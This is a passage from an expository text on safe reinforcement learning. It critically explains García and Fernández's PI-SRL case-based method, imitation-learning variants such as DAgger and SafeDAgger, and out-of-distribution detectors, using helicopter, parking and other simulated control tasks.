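A correct alarm can also come too late, because the helicopter may already be about to crash when it enters an unknown state. The teacher can then only postpone the accident. García and Fernández later addressed this with a risk function that rises gradually as the agent approaches the boundary between known and unknown states.

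### Metres, degrees and pixels

Everything so far has assumed that the distance between two states is meaningful. It is when the states are points on a line, but the helicopter's state combines metres, metres per second, rates of rotation and orientation. Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences regardless of units, so measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would make a change in position count a hundred times as much.

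If the agent compares the raw numbers with θ at 0.3, a drift of 0.3 metres reaches the threshold, even though the helicopter crashes only at 20 metres from the target point. The orientation numbers come from a quaternion, a way of describing rotations in which a tilt of φ degrees about one axis appears as sin(φ/2). A tilt of 30 degrees crashes the helicopter but changes this number by only sin 15°, or about 0.26. If nothing else differed, an agent that had only flown level would treat a helicopter at the crash limit as familiar. In practice, a tilting helicopter also starts to slide and rotate, which increases the distance, but the agent should not have to depend on that.

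One remedy is to divide each variable by its crash limit. The drift of 0.3 metres then counts as 0.015 and the tilt of 30 degrees counts as 1, but someone has to know the limits. Another is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in safe flights, which the agent can calculate from the teacher's recordings. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres per second for speed and 2 degrees for tilt, then an extra 1 metre per second and an extra 4 degrees both count as 2.

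Mahalanobis distance extends this idea to variables that change together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current state, μ is the average of the recorded states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. If the helicopter normally tilts forward when it speeds up, a strong tilt without any speed will stand out, even if neither value is unusual on its own.

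The standard version measures distance from the average state, which can be a poor reference point. At one stage of the parking experiment, the case base contained routes round both sides of the obstacle. The average of positions on two such routes can lie inside the obstacle, and a collision would then count as the most familiar state. An agent can avoid this by measuring the distance to its nearest case instead, using the same scaling.

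García and Fernández recognise that Euclidean distance doesn't suit many problems and that researchers have developed ways to learn a better measure from data. They don't use these methods, and they test only on tasks where Euclidean distance had already worked for others. Their good results are therefore weak evidence that their approach would work where Euclidean distance is misleading.

Distance between raw camera images is a poor measure of danger. A slight camera movement changes almost every pixel but leaves the danger the same, while a child stepping into the road far ahead changes only a few pixels. Two images can have similar pixel values and require opposite actions, which breaks the premise that nearby states have similar best actions. The designer therefore needs to convert each image into a shorter list of numbers that reflects what matters for the task, and the quality of that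 conversion limits how well the alarm can work.

### Newer ways to detect unfamiliar states

Researchers now study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes states that the agent rarely met in training from environments that respond to its actions differently than before. The distance rule addresses unfamiliar states, but it can miss a changed environment, as the parking test with stronger disturbances suggests. The paper's detector learns how states normally follow one another and looks for transitions that do not fit, with a guarantee on the rate of correct detections.

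In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. They trained a policy, recorded normal flights and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and delayed readings. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a time step with the fault as more unusual than a normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Detector scores often drift during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same time steps.

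In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six tasks, using the four faults they could control reliably in every task. They also introduced a new detector, ACTI.

| Detector | What it checks | Moon lander, nine faults | Six tasks, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
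| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average state | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Kernel density | how closely recorded states surround this one | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| PEDM | whether the next state matches a prediction | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| ACTI | whether transitions look normal over 20 steps | not tested | 0.958 |

Kernel density is similar, though not identical, to García and Fernández's rule. It is the closest match in the table because it places a small bump around each recorded state and adds up the bumps at the current state. It becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. In the six-task comparison, it scored 0.816 on the lander, which has eight variables, and 0.652 on a simulated four-legged robot with 27 variables.

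On the moon lander, kernel density was the best detector for a sudden shift in the readings (0.997) and for a stuck engine control (0.919), since both produce unusual states. When readings are delayed, the agent sees the lander as it was up to ten steps earlier, and each of those states looks ordinary. Mittag and colleagues note that detectors based only on the state cannot detect this fault. PEDM did best on it but scored only 0.697.

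A detector with a good score can also be slow to raise the alarm or raise too many false ones. For the stuck control, Mahalanobis distance took an average of 32 steps to raise the alarm and kernel density took 45. To catch 95% of the time steps with this fault, kernel density would also have flagged about half of the normal ones. PEDM had the best average score, but its alarm was set so cautiously that it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, across the nine faults.

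ACTI predicts each state from the previous one and the action, and it also makes the prediction in reverse. Mittag and colleagues found no benefit from the reverse prediction and recommend a version without it. Using the action improved the score by only 0.010. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 in a test at medium severity, but an agent in danger may crash in fewer than 20 steps.

One of the six tasks, a simplified version of the video game Breakout, gives some evidence about images. The researchers used a fixed random formula to convert four frames, each a grid of ten by ten squares, into 128 numbers. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.797 and kernel density 0.693, compared with 0.909 for ACTI. Distance was still informative, but these images are far simpler than those from a camera.

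These results do not show that García and Fernández should have checked transitions instead of distance. In the six-task comparison, three of the four faults corrupt the recorded readings and the fourth jams the controls. García and Fernández's agent has working sensors and controls, and it gets into danger by exploring. A helicopter can respond to every command as predicted while it flies into a region where the agent does not know what to do. Mittag and colleagues say that transition models cannot detect this problem. They combined ACTI with a distance-based detector to cover it, but the combination scored 0.957, about the same as ACTI alone. None of their faults sends an agent with working sensors and controls into unfamiliar states, so the distance measure had little chance to help.

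## Copying a teacher into a case base

Every state is unknown to an agent with an empty case base, so the agent needs some cases before it can explore. PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) gets them by copying a teacher, a method called behavioural cloning.

The obvious method is to let the teacher do the task, store every state with the teacher's action, and then have the agent take the action stored with the nearest state. García and Fernández tried this informally on the helicopter. After 100 flights they had 600,000 cases, but the copied policy kept crashing.

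### How small errors add up

A policy that copies the nearest case takes the same action in every state near that case, whereas the teacher would adjust the action slightly from one state to the next. Suppose the helicopter is tilted 11 degrees and the nearest case was recorded at 10. The stored correction is slightly too weak, so it leaves the helicopter a little further from level than the teacher would have. The next case then fits slightly less well, and the next error tends to be larger. Eventually the helicopter reaches states that the teacher flies too well to enter, so recording more of the teacher's flights adds few cases there.

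*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the same thing happening in the video game Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up right against one and stayed there, because it had no example of how to get unstuck.

An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell limits how much these errors can cost:

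J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The teacher's policy is π*, the copy is π, and ε is the probability that the copy picks a different action from the teacher in the states the teacher visits. T is squared because the copy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps.

For a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, we would expect only 0.6 mistakes on the teacher's own path. But the bound allows an extra cost of 3,600, out of a possible 6,000. This is a worst case, and many tasks are more forgiving, but Ross and colleagues point to examples where the cost really does grow with the square of T. (The bound counts each action as right or wrong, so to use it for a helicopter someone must decide how large a difference counts as a mistake.)

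### Letting the copy act while the teacher stands by

PI-SRL's first step starts with an empty case base and a value for θ, the distance from the nearest case beyond which a state is unknown. It then works as follows:

1. The agent finds the case nearest to the current state.
2. If the state is known, the agent takes the action in that case and stores nothing.
3. If the state is unknown, the teacher acts. The agent stores the state and the teacher's action as a new case, with a provisional value of 0.
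4. The agent repeats this at every time step until the episode ends.
5. If the case base now holds more than η cases, the agent deletes the least-used ones until η remain.

The teacher does nearly everything at first, and the agent takes over as the case base fills up. The teacher hardly acted after about 50 episodes in the parking and pole-balancing tasks, and after about 25 in the business simulator.

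PI-SRL differs from storing everything mainly in who controls the helicopter while the agent collects cases. A teacher who flies all the time produces cases only along its own path. In PI-SRL, the copy flies until its errors take it more than θ from every stored case. The teacher then takes over, and the agent records how the teacher recovers. The case base therefore gains examples where the copy goes wrong, instead of filling up with near-duplicates.

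This also makes collecting cases more dangerous than watching the teacher, because an imperfect copy is in control part of the time. García and Fernández say PI-SRL is "completely safe" if the agent runs only this first step. The learning runs they show for parking and pole-balancing contain no failures, which is good evidence for those tasks. The claim is too strong in general, because it requires a teacher who can recover from any state the copy's errors might lead to.

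### How many cases to keep

A large case base takes longer to search, and a helicopter can't wait for its next command. García and Fernández speed up the search with k-d trees, which organise the cases so that the agent needn't check all of them, but these don't reduce the memory required. They therefore set a limit:

η = n + Σᵢ ⌊maxⱼ d(s₀ᵢ, sⱼᵢ) / θ⌋

To calculate it, they run the teacher several times. The formula allows one case for each of the n states in the first run. For each step i, they find the largest distance between the state in the first run, s₀ᵢ, and the state at the same step in any other run, sⱼᵢ. Dividing this distance by θ and rounding down gives the number of extra cases for that step.

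Suppose θ is 1, the first run has four states, and the largest distances are 0, 0.6, 1.7 and 3.2. These distances allow 0, 0, 1 and 3 extra cases, so the limit is 8. If every run were identical, the limit would be 4.

For pole-balancing, which has 10,000 steps and little randomness, the formula gave a limit of 12,572. For the helicopter it gave 49,735, or about seven extra cases per step, because the wind makes each flight different. The limits for parking and the business simulator were 207 and 513.

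The formula is only a rough guide. It counts the cases needed to cover a straight line, but states can spread in many directions. Covering a flat disc with a radius of 3.2 would take more than ten cases with θ at 1, and a twelve-dimensional region could take far more. But a hovering helicopter keeps returning to similar states, so one case can serve many steps. García and Fernández support the formula by showing that its limits worked in their four tasks.

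When the case base is too large, the agent must choose which cases to delete. Other researchers had proposed deleting the cases that contribute least to overall accuracy, or those that cause the largest errors elsewhere. García and Fernández considered these methods too slow because scoring every case would require repeated passes through the case base. Deleting the least-used cases takes much less computation, but they acknowledge that it may discard valuable experience of unusual situations.

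Deleting the least-used case can be unsafe, because it may be the one that records how the teacher recovered from a rare gust. The first step stores only cases that are more than θ apart, so deleting a case always makes its own state unknown again. If the gust returns, the agent asks the teacher and relearns the recovery. The loss is more serious if the teacher is no longer available. States between the deleted case and a neighbour may also remain known, in which case the agent uses the neighbour's less suitable action.

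### How well the copy performs

García and Fernández compared the copied policy with the teacher and with a policy that stored every case from the teacher's runs. Higher scores are better, including for the helicopter, whose scores are negative.

| Task | Teacher | PI-SRL's copy | Storing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-balancing, reward | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, usually failed |
| Helicopter, reward | −78,036 | −85,130 | kept crashing |
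| Business simulator, profit in euros | 5.24 million | 4.02 million | 3.98 million |

The copy was almost as good as the teacher at pole-balancing. On the helicopter task it was about 9% worse but did not crash. In the business simulator, where the agent sets prices, advertising and eight other variables for a company, it made 23% less profit than the teacher. The copy never did better than the teacher, as we would expect from a method that only imitates.

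The policy that stored every case still performed poorly, despite having more cases than PI-SRL. In the helicopter task, it learned from 15 flights, which gave it up to 90,000 cases, while PI-SRL was limited to 49,735.

In the business simulator and parking tasks, however, storing everything worked about as well as PI-SRL. These tasks are short: a game in the business simulator has 52 steps and parking takes at most about 200, compared with 10,000 for pole-balancing and 6,000 for the helicopter. This fits the T² bound, since errors have less time to build up in a short task. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so they can't show that length explains the result, but it seems sensible to try simple copying first when episodes are short.

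### DAgger: the learner drives and the teacher corrects

Ross and colleagues proposed a similar method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The teacher does the task once, and a learner trains on the recording. The learner then does the task itself, and the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited. The learner adds these states and actions to the earlier examples, trains again on the full set, and repeats the process.

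One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the correct steering. Plain copying did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

With enough rounds of training, DAgger has a better error bound:

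J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε is now measured in the states that the learner visits, so it may differ from the ε of plain copying. If both are 1 in 10,000 and u is 5, the extra cost on a 6,000-step flight is at most 3 plus the constant, instead of 3,600 for plain copying.

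But u is small only if the teacher can recover from the mistake, and no teacher can recover from a crash. If a crash is penalized by 1 at every remaining step, u can be almost as large as T. The new bound is then no better than the old one, so the guarantee is weakest in the tasks where safety matters most.

DAgger also isn't designed to collect its examples safely. The learner is in control, and the teacher's answer doesn't change what happens next. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back, but a crashed helicopter can't be reset that way. Ross and colleagues do let the teacher take some of the actions in early rounds, but at random rather than when the learner is in trouble.

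### Handing control back to the teacher

Zhang and Cho (2016) identify another problem with DAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. People find it hard to steer well when the car doesn't respond to their steering, and giving the correct action at every step soon exhausts them.

Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. If so, the teacher drives and the learner stores the example. Otherwise the learner drives and stores nothing. The loop is very similar to PI-SRL's first step, except that the teacher takes over when the network predicts a disagreement rather than when the state is unfamiliar.

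Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with a rule-based controller as the teacher. SafeDAgger and DAgger trained on equal numbers of new examples, but DAgger chose its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round. After three rounds, SafeDAgger's learner drove the test tracks perfectly on its own. Even a plain copy of the teacher drove perfectly if it could hand control to the teacher, which then drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

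Zhang and Cho conclude that a learner can train this way without any catastrophic experience, but this depends on the quality of the second network. That network predicts disagreement with the teacher, which is an imperfect measure of danger because a small difference in steering may cause a collision beside another car, while a large one may be harmless on an empty road. Their version also ignored the brake, so a learner that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

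*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) adds a check for unfamiliar states. The learner may act only if its action is close to the teacher's and its uncertainty is low. The method measures uncertainty by how much the proposed action varies across several networks trained for the same task. This variation tends to be larger in states unlike the training examples, so it works much like distance from the nearest case.

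These methods differ in who is acting when the learner collects a new example:

| Method | Who acts during collection | What the learner stores |
|---|---|---|
| Storing everything | the teacher | every state the teacher visits |
| PI-SRL, first step | the agent in known states, otherwise the teacher | unknown states |
| DAgger | the learner, after the first round | every state the learner visits |
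| SafeDAgger | the learner, unless it expects to disagree with the teacher | states where it expects to disagree |

Storing everything is the safest way to collect examples, but in a long task it may produce a dangerous policy. DAgger makes collection riskier but may produce a safer policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a trade-off between covering enough states, staying safe and limiting the teacher's effort. Handing over control is a compromise between the three, and its safety depends on how reliably the learner stops when it should.

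### Robots that learn when to ask

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to improve the decision about when an agent should ask for help in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. They argue that a fixed uncertainty threshold makes the agent keep asking for help in situations it has already mastered, and that distance from the nearest example works poorly when a state contains many variables.

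The AIM method learns to predict when the teacher would step in. A network gives low scores to the teacher's actions and high scores to agent actions that clearly differ from the teacher's. Temporal-difference learning spreads the high scores back to earlier states, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the agent improves, its actions score lower and it asks for help less often.

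In a driving simulator where each state has 259 variables, Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. AIM's agent then reached its destination in 82% of tests, compared with 84% for the teacher, 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 33% for plain copying. Without the temporal-difference errors, AIM's rate fell to 57%, so looking ahead seems to matter a great deal. But the teacher was a trained network standing in for a person, and the tests took place after training, so the results don't include crashes during training.

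The complaint about repeated questions applies less to PI-SRL, because the agent stores each answer as a case, which makes the surrounding states known. But during the first step, the agent won't ask the teacher again in those states, even if the copied action works badly there.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a related problem in robots that follow written instructions. Their robot searches its memory for demonstrations whose camera images resemble the current view, and a neural network uses them to choose an action. In one task, an earlier system of this kind moved a bowl the wrong way even though it had retrieved suitable demonstrations for putting the bowl on a cabinet.

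R2-VLA estimates how far its action is from what an expert would do, and asks for help if the estimate is above a threshold. It can then add the expert's correction to its memory. On simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over an earlier system. Some of that gain comes directly from the expert, who takes over at the hardest moments.

To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues run complete test tasks and count the failures. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 10% and the robot fails in 3 out of 100 tests. If the true rate were 10%, three or fewer failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so the threshold probably meets the target. The test has to be stricter when they try many thresholds. Unlike García and Fernández's θ, this threshold is based on actual failures. But the robot has to fail some of the tests to show which thresholds are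 too lax, whereas García and Fernández calculate θ from a run by the teacher.

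## Exploring around stored cases to improve on the teacher

A copied policy is unlikely to perform better than its teacher, and García and Fernández assume the teacher is far from optimal. In PI-SRL's second step, the agent tries to improve on the copy. It makes small random changes to its stored actions, keeps the changes that seem to help, and still lets the teacher choose the action in unknown states.

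### Putting a value on each case

To judge whether a change has helped, the agent needs an estimate of the return it would get without the change. The copying step left every case with a provisional value of 0, so the agent first runs the copied policy, unchanged, for a number of episodes. In each episode, it records the return from the first time it uses each case to the end of the episode. The average of these returns becomes the case's value, V(s). If the returns after one case in three flights are −48, −55 and −47, its value is −50. This average over complete episodes is called a Monte Carlo estimate.

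### What happens in one episode

The agent then starts to explore. Each episode goes like this:

1. The agent finds the case nearest to the current state.
2. If the state is known, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action and carries out the result. It writes the changed action on a list but leaves the case base alone for now.
3. If the state is unknown, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known state. The agent lists each of these states with the teacher's action.
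4. At the end of the episode, the agent values each listed unknown state at the return that followed it.
5. The agent compares the episode's total reward with the best total so far. If the new total is more than 5% worse, the agent throws the whole list away.
6. Otherwise, the agent adds the unknown states to the case base and checks the changed actions one by one. A changed action replaces the stored one only if its temporal-difference error is positive.
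7. If the case base has outgrown its limit, the agent deletes the least-used cases.

For example, a helicopter agent whose best flight scored −13,940 learns only from flights that score above −14,637. (The published algorithm sets the best total to 0 at the start. Helicopter scores are negative, so a working version has to begin with the score of an actual flight, or the agent would never learn anything.)

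To see how a single update works, take one of the helicopter's four controls. A case has a stored setting of 0.20 and a value of −50. The noise changes the setting to 0.21, the agent receives a reward of −3, and the next state has a value of −46. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is

δ = −3 + 0.99 × (−46) − (−50) = 1.46

The error is positive, so the agent changes the action from 0.20 to 0.21. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises by 0.146 to about −49.85. If the next state had been worth −48, the error would have been −0.52, and the agent would have changed neither the action nor the value.

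Many small replacements can add up to a new route. In the parking task, the copied policy took the long way round the upper side of the obstacle. After 50 trials with a high σ, the car still passed on that side but cut closer to the obstacle. After 100 trials, the agent had found a shorter route round the lower side, and the case base contained cases for both routes. By trial 200, the agent had deleted the cases for the upper route, and only the lower one remained.

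When the agent throws away the list from a poor episode, it also loses the teacher's answers, so it may have to ask again in the same states. This may be one reason PI-SRL's requests for help stayed almost constant during its second step in García and Fernández's 2019 helicopter experiments.

### Learning only from good outcomes

Hado van Hasselt and Marco Wiering had used a similar update in CACLA, a 2007 algorithm for continuous actions. In such tasks, a good result points to an action worth repeating, but a bad result gives little guidance, because if steering slightly left goes badly, steering slightly right may be no better. CACLA uses only the sign of the error to decide whether to change the policy. According to *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Continuous Actor-Critic for Efficient Robotic Visuomotor Skill Learning* (2018), this makes it less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

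But a good result may be luck. *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) explains that an action's average temporal-difference error equals its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. An action with a positive average is therefore worth adopting. PI-SRL, however, uses a single error, which depends on the wind as well as the action.

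Suppose a steady action's reward and next state always give it an estimated value of −50, which is also the value of the case. A riskier action gets −44 or −62 with equal probability, so it is worse on average, at −53. But if the agent tries it once and gets −44, the error is +6, so the riskier action replaces the steady one and the value of the case rises to −49.4. If the noise later reproduces the steady action, its error is −50 + 49.4 = −0.6, so the agent won't switch back to it.

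CACLA could recover from this mistake. It changes its policy only after a positive error, but it updates its value estimate after every error. The estimate would therefore fall towards −53, and the steady action would then produce a positive error. CACLA also moves its policy only part of the way towards a successful action, whereas PI-SRL overwrites the stored action. Because PI-SRL ignores negative errors, the value of a stored case can only rise, and it drifts towards the best outcomes the agent has seen.

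García and Fernández acknowledge that their update can be seen as risk-seeking. In their 2015 survey, they mention the opposite approach, by Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier, which gives extra weight to unexpectedly bad events. That seems a more natural choice for an agent that must not crash, although the agent would still have to experience those events to learn from them.

### How much the 5% rule helps

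Rejecting poor episodes reduces the effect of luck. An episode's total over 6,000 steps depends much less on any one gust than a single error does, and a lucky step in a poor flight changes nothing because the flight is rejected. In the helicopter task, a crash also carries a large penalty, which should keep the agent from copying actions from flights that ended in a crash.

But this also hides evidence against actions that are occasionally dangerous. Suppose a sharper correction improves 99 flights out of 100 and causes a crash in the other. The agent learns from the 99 good flights and throws away its list from the crash, so nothing in the case base reflects the danger.

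The best total can be due to luck. A flight in calm air may set a record that the agent can't approach in ordinary wind. From then on, the agent learns mostly from other calm flights, so it learns little about handling gusts.

In pole-balancing, the rule can even accept an episode that ends in failure, because the published reward has no penalty for dropping the pole. If the best episode so far earned 9,292 points, the teacher's average, the agent accepts any total above about 8,827. At the same rate of scoring, it would reach that total after 9,500 of the 10,000 steps, so it could learn from an episode in which the pole fell near the end.

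The agent also has no way to undo a bad change. It may replace thousands of actions after one good episode without first testing the new combination. If the policy gets worse, later episodes score below the record, so the agent stops learning from them but keeps the worse actions. A simple safeguard would be to save the old case base and restore it if the scores drop.

One experiment suggests that these problems need not be serious in practice. García and Fernández started the second step from a near-optimal helicopter policy with an average score of −13,940 and explored with σ = 0.009, the setting that had given the best reward. The policy didn't get worse and seemed to improve slightly.

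### Four tasks and two rivals

The main experiments simulated parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and running a business. García and Fernández averaged their results over ten runs of each method. A run consisted of 500 parking trials, 12,000 pole-balancing trials, 5,000 flights or 100 business games. In pole-balancing, the agent failed if the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. In the business simulator, the agent failed if the company went bankrupt, which happened when losses exceeded 10% of its net assets.

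One rival was the evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition. The other was the adapted version of Geibel and Wysotzki's learner, which rates states by their value and risk of failure. García and Fernández tested it with three balances between value and risk in each task.

The experiments were designed to give every method a similar start. The evolutionary method's teachers included the one that PI-SRL used, and the risk-sensitive learner began with PI-SRL's copied case base. But PI-SRL could also call its teacher throughout learning, while the evolutionary method used its teachers only to form the first generation. Some of PI-SRL's safety advantage may therefore come from this continued access to its teacher, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the small changes or the distance rule. The evolutionary method was also built to win a competition on reward,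 so it avoided crashes only because they reduced its reward.

### Reward against collisions in the parking task

In parking, PI-SRL earned its highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 trials, with σ at 0.09. That is about 6.1 per trial, compared with 4.75 for the teacher. But at this setting it also collided an average of 78.8 times, or in nearly one trial in six.

At lower values of σ, the car never collided but hardly improved on the teacher. When García and Fernández raised σ to 0.9, collisions rose sharply and the total reward fell.

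García and Fernández give two values for the medium setting: 0.0009, the same as the low setting, in one part of their discussion, and 0.009 in another. The second is probably right, because in the helicopter and business tasks each setting is ten times the one below it. They consistently give 0.09 for the best-scoring setting.

Noise in the experiment may explain why the low setting achieved so little. The task included random disturbances to the steering with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than 100 times the low setting of 0.0009. The rewards had the same amount of noise, which was as large as the reward of −0.1 for an ordinary step. A positive error at this setting was therefore almost no evidence that the changed action was better. With σ at 0.09, the agent's own changes were about as large as the disturbances, so their effects were easier to detect. They were also large enough to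 cause accidents, since a change of 0.09 turns the wheels by about 4 degrees.

The evolutionary method reached similar final performance but learned more slowly and had more collisions. The risk-sensitive learner earned its best reward when it gave most weight to value, but with that weighting it consistently crashed the car.

### Most of the helicopter's improvement came without crashes

The helicopter results are more encouraging. Over 5,000 flights, PI-SRL with σ at 0.009 scored a total of −7.57 × 10⁷, compared with −7.13 × 10⁷ for the evolutionary method. With σ at 0.0009 it had no crashes but scored only −18.01 × 10⁷. Dividing these totals by the number of flights makes them easier to compare with the teacher:

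| Policy | Average reward per flight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,036 | none |
| PI-SRL's copy, before exploration | −85,130 | none |
| PI-SRL exploring with σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | none |
| PI-SRL exploring with σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | significantly more |

At the crash-free setting, the agent did not crash in ten runs of 5,000 flights, and it lost less than half as many points per flight as the teacher. Its improvement over the copy was about 70% as large as at the next higher setting. García and Fernández describe this performance as weak, which is true compared with the higher setting, but the crash-free setting would usually be the better choice for a real helicopter.

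The evolutionary method scored about 6% better than PI-SRL's best setting, and all its crashes came early in learning. PI-SRL had fewer crashes, but they came later. The later crashes may have happened because σ stayed the same throughout a run, so the agent kept taking risks after its policy had become good. The one-sided update could also have contributed, by gradually filling the case base with actions that usually work but occasionally fail. García and Fernández don't test either explanation. The timing matters when an agent learns first in a simulator and then on a real machine, because early crashes would happen in the simulator and late ones might not.

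### Pole-balancing and running a company

In pole-balancing, PI-SRL earned the most reward with σ at 0.00009 and had fewer failures than the evolutionary method, which had the most failures of any method. The reward fell when σ was ten times larger. The risk-sensitive learner balanced the pole poorly when it rated states by risk alone.

In the business simulator, the agent's company competes against five others run by hand-written programs. PI-SRL had no bankruptcies with σ at 0.9 or 9. With σ at 90, it earned the highest total reward of any method but went bankrupt a few times. The risk-sensitive learner went bankrupt occasionally, but too rarely to learn its risk function, so it couldn't learn to avoid bankruptcy.

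The values of σ differ widely from task to task because σ has the same units as the actions. A value of 90 may be a modest change to an advertising budget, but it would be far too large for a steering command that runs from −1 to 1. A designer therefore can't reuse a safe setting from one task in another.

García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL had the best reward and the fewest failures in every task except the helicopter, but this is true only if we pick one σ for reward and another for failures. In parking and the business simulator, the settings with no failures did not earn the highest reward. Their comparison of complete results is fairer, because it counts one result as beating another only if it is at least as good on both reward and failures and better on at least one. PI-SRL's high σ setting beat the evolutionary method in parking, pole-balancing and the business simulator. In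 the helicopter task, neither beat the other, because the evolutionary method earned more and PI-SRL crashed less.

### Is the copy really safe?

The parking results support García and Fernández's claim that copying alone is "completely safe" as long as conditions stay the same. With σ at 0, the agent had no collisions in ten runs of 500 trials each. If the true collision rate were above about 1 in 1,700 trials, the chance of seeing at least one collision would have been over 95%.

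But the same policy hit the wall repeatedly when García and Fernández raised the steering disturbances from 0.1 to 0.3, even though σ was still 0 and the teacher took over in unknown states. With even larger disturbances, every trial ended in a collision.

Surprisingly, the agent's reward rose slightly during the test with 0.3. The disturbances pushed the car off its usual route and into unknown states, where the teacher took over. When a trial went well, the agent stored what the teacher had done. The disturbances helped it find new routes this way, but they couldn't replace deliberate exploration, because the agent has access only to the command it sent. With σ at 0, this is always the stored command, so the agent can add the teacher's actions to the case base but never improve an action already there.

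The safety of the copy also depends on how good the copied policy is. In a second test, García and Fernández started the helicopter's second step from two worse policies. The poor one averaged −91,724 and crashed occasionally. The very poor one averaged −108,548 and crashed on nearly every flight. The safe copy had averaged −85,130 without crashing. The poor policy's average was only 8% worse, so a designer who looks only at average reward could easily miss that it sometimes crashes.

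Starting from the poor policy, the agent still learned to fly almost as well as possible, but it crashed more often while learning than it did from a safe start. Starting from the very poor policy, it crashed even more often and improved only somewhat before it got stuck. García and Fernández point out that both policies began close to the error states, and that crashes became rarer as learning moved the known region away from those states.

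In that test, García and Fernández changed only the starting case base. They later tried poor and very poor teachers, with similar results. PI-SRL reached near-optimal flying with a teacher that crashed occasionally, but it did much worse with one that crashed constantly. An agent can therefore learn a good policy from a flawed teacher, but it may crash while learning, which is a serious problem if it has only one helicopter.

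Besides a capable teacher, then, "completely safe" assumes an environment that doesn't become much harsher after the copying is finished.

### Choosing σ by raising it

A low σ is safer, but the agent may get stuck with a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would work better. García and Fernández suggest starting with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it from run to run until the policy is accurate or the damage becomes high.

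If σ rose tenfold each time, the designer would need six runs to get from there to the best parking setting. Even if the earlier runs had no collisions, the last would have about 79. Testing whether an even higher σ worked better would take another run, with far more collisions and a lower reward. In the helicopter task, the first sign that σ was too high would be a crash.

A crash-free run at one value of σ is also weak evidence that the next value is safe, because the risk can rise very quickly. Suppose a helicopter in some state crashes if the change to one control is larger than 0.04 in either direction. When σ is 0.01, that limit is four standard deviations, and a change exceeds it about once in 16,000 tries. When σ is 0.02, a change exceeds it about once in 22 tries, and when σ is 0.1, more than two times out of three. A designer who raises σ tenfold at a time could go from no crashes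 to constant ones in one step. Smaller steps are safer but require many more runs.

The designer could choose σ in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But the steering test shows how much the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. A σ chosen in simulated calm air could be far too high for a windy airfield.

In their later algorithm, PR-SRL, García and Fernández therefore try to improve safety without changing σ. In their helicopter experiments, they keep it at 0.009, the setting that gave PI-SRL its best reward, and have the agent call the teacher before it reaches an unknown state.

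## Asking the teacher before the boundary is reached

PI-SRL's agent flies the helicopter itself until it enters an unknown state, and by then the teacher may only be able to postpone a crash. García and Fernández designed a successor, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), to bring the teacher in earlier. Its agent can hand over control in any state, and is more likely to do so the farther the state is from the nearest case.

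### Following an old policy some of the time

PR-SRL shares control between agent and teacher through policy reuse, a method first used to carry experience from one task to another. In *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, Fernández and Veloso (2012) describe a learner that chooses among its current policy, random actions and policies from earlier tasks. For example, a robot that has learned the way to one office could use that policy to help it find the office next door.

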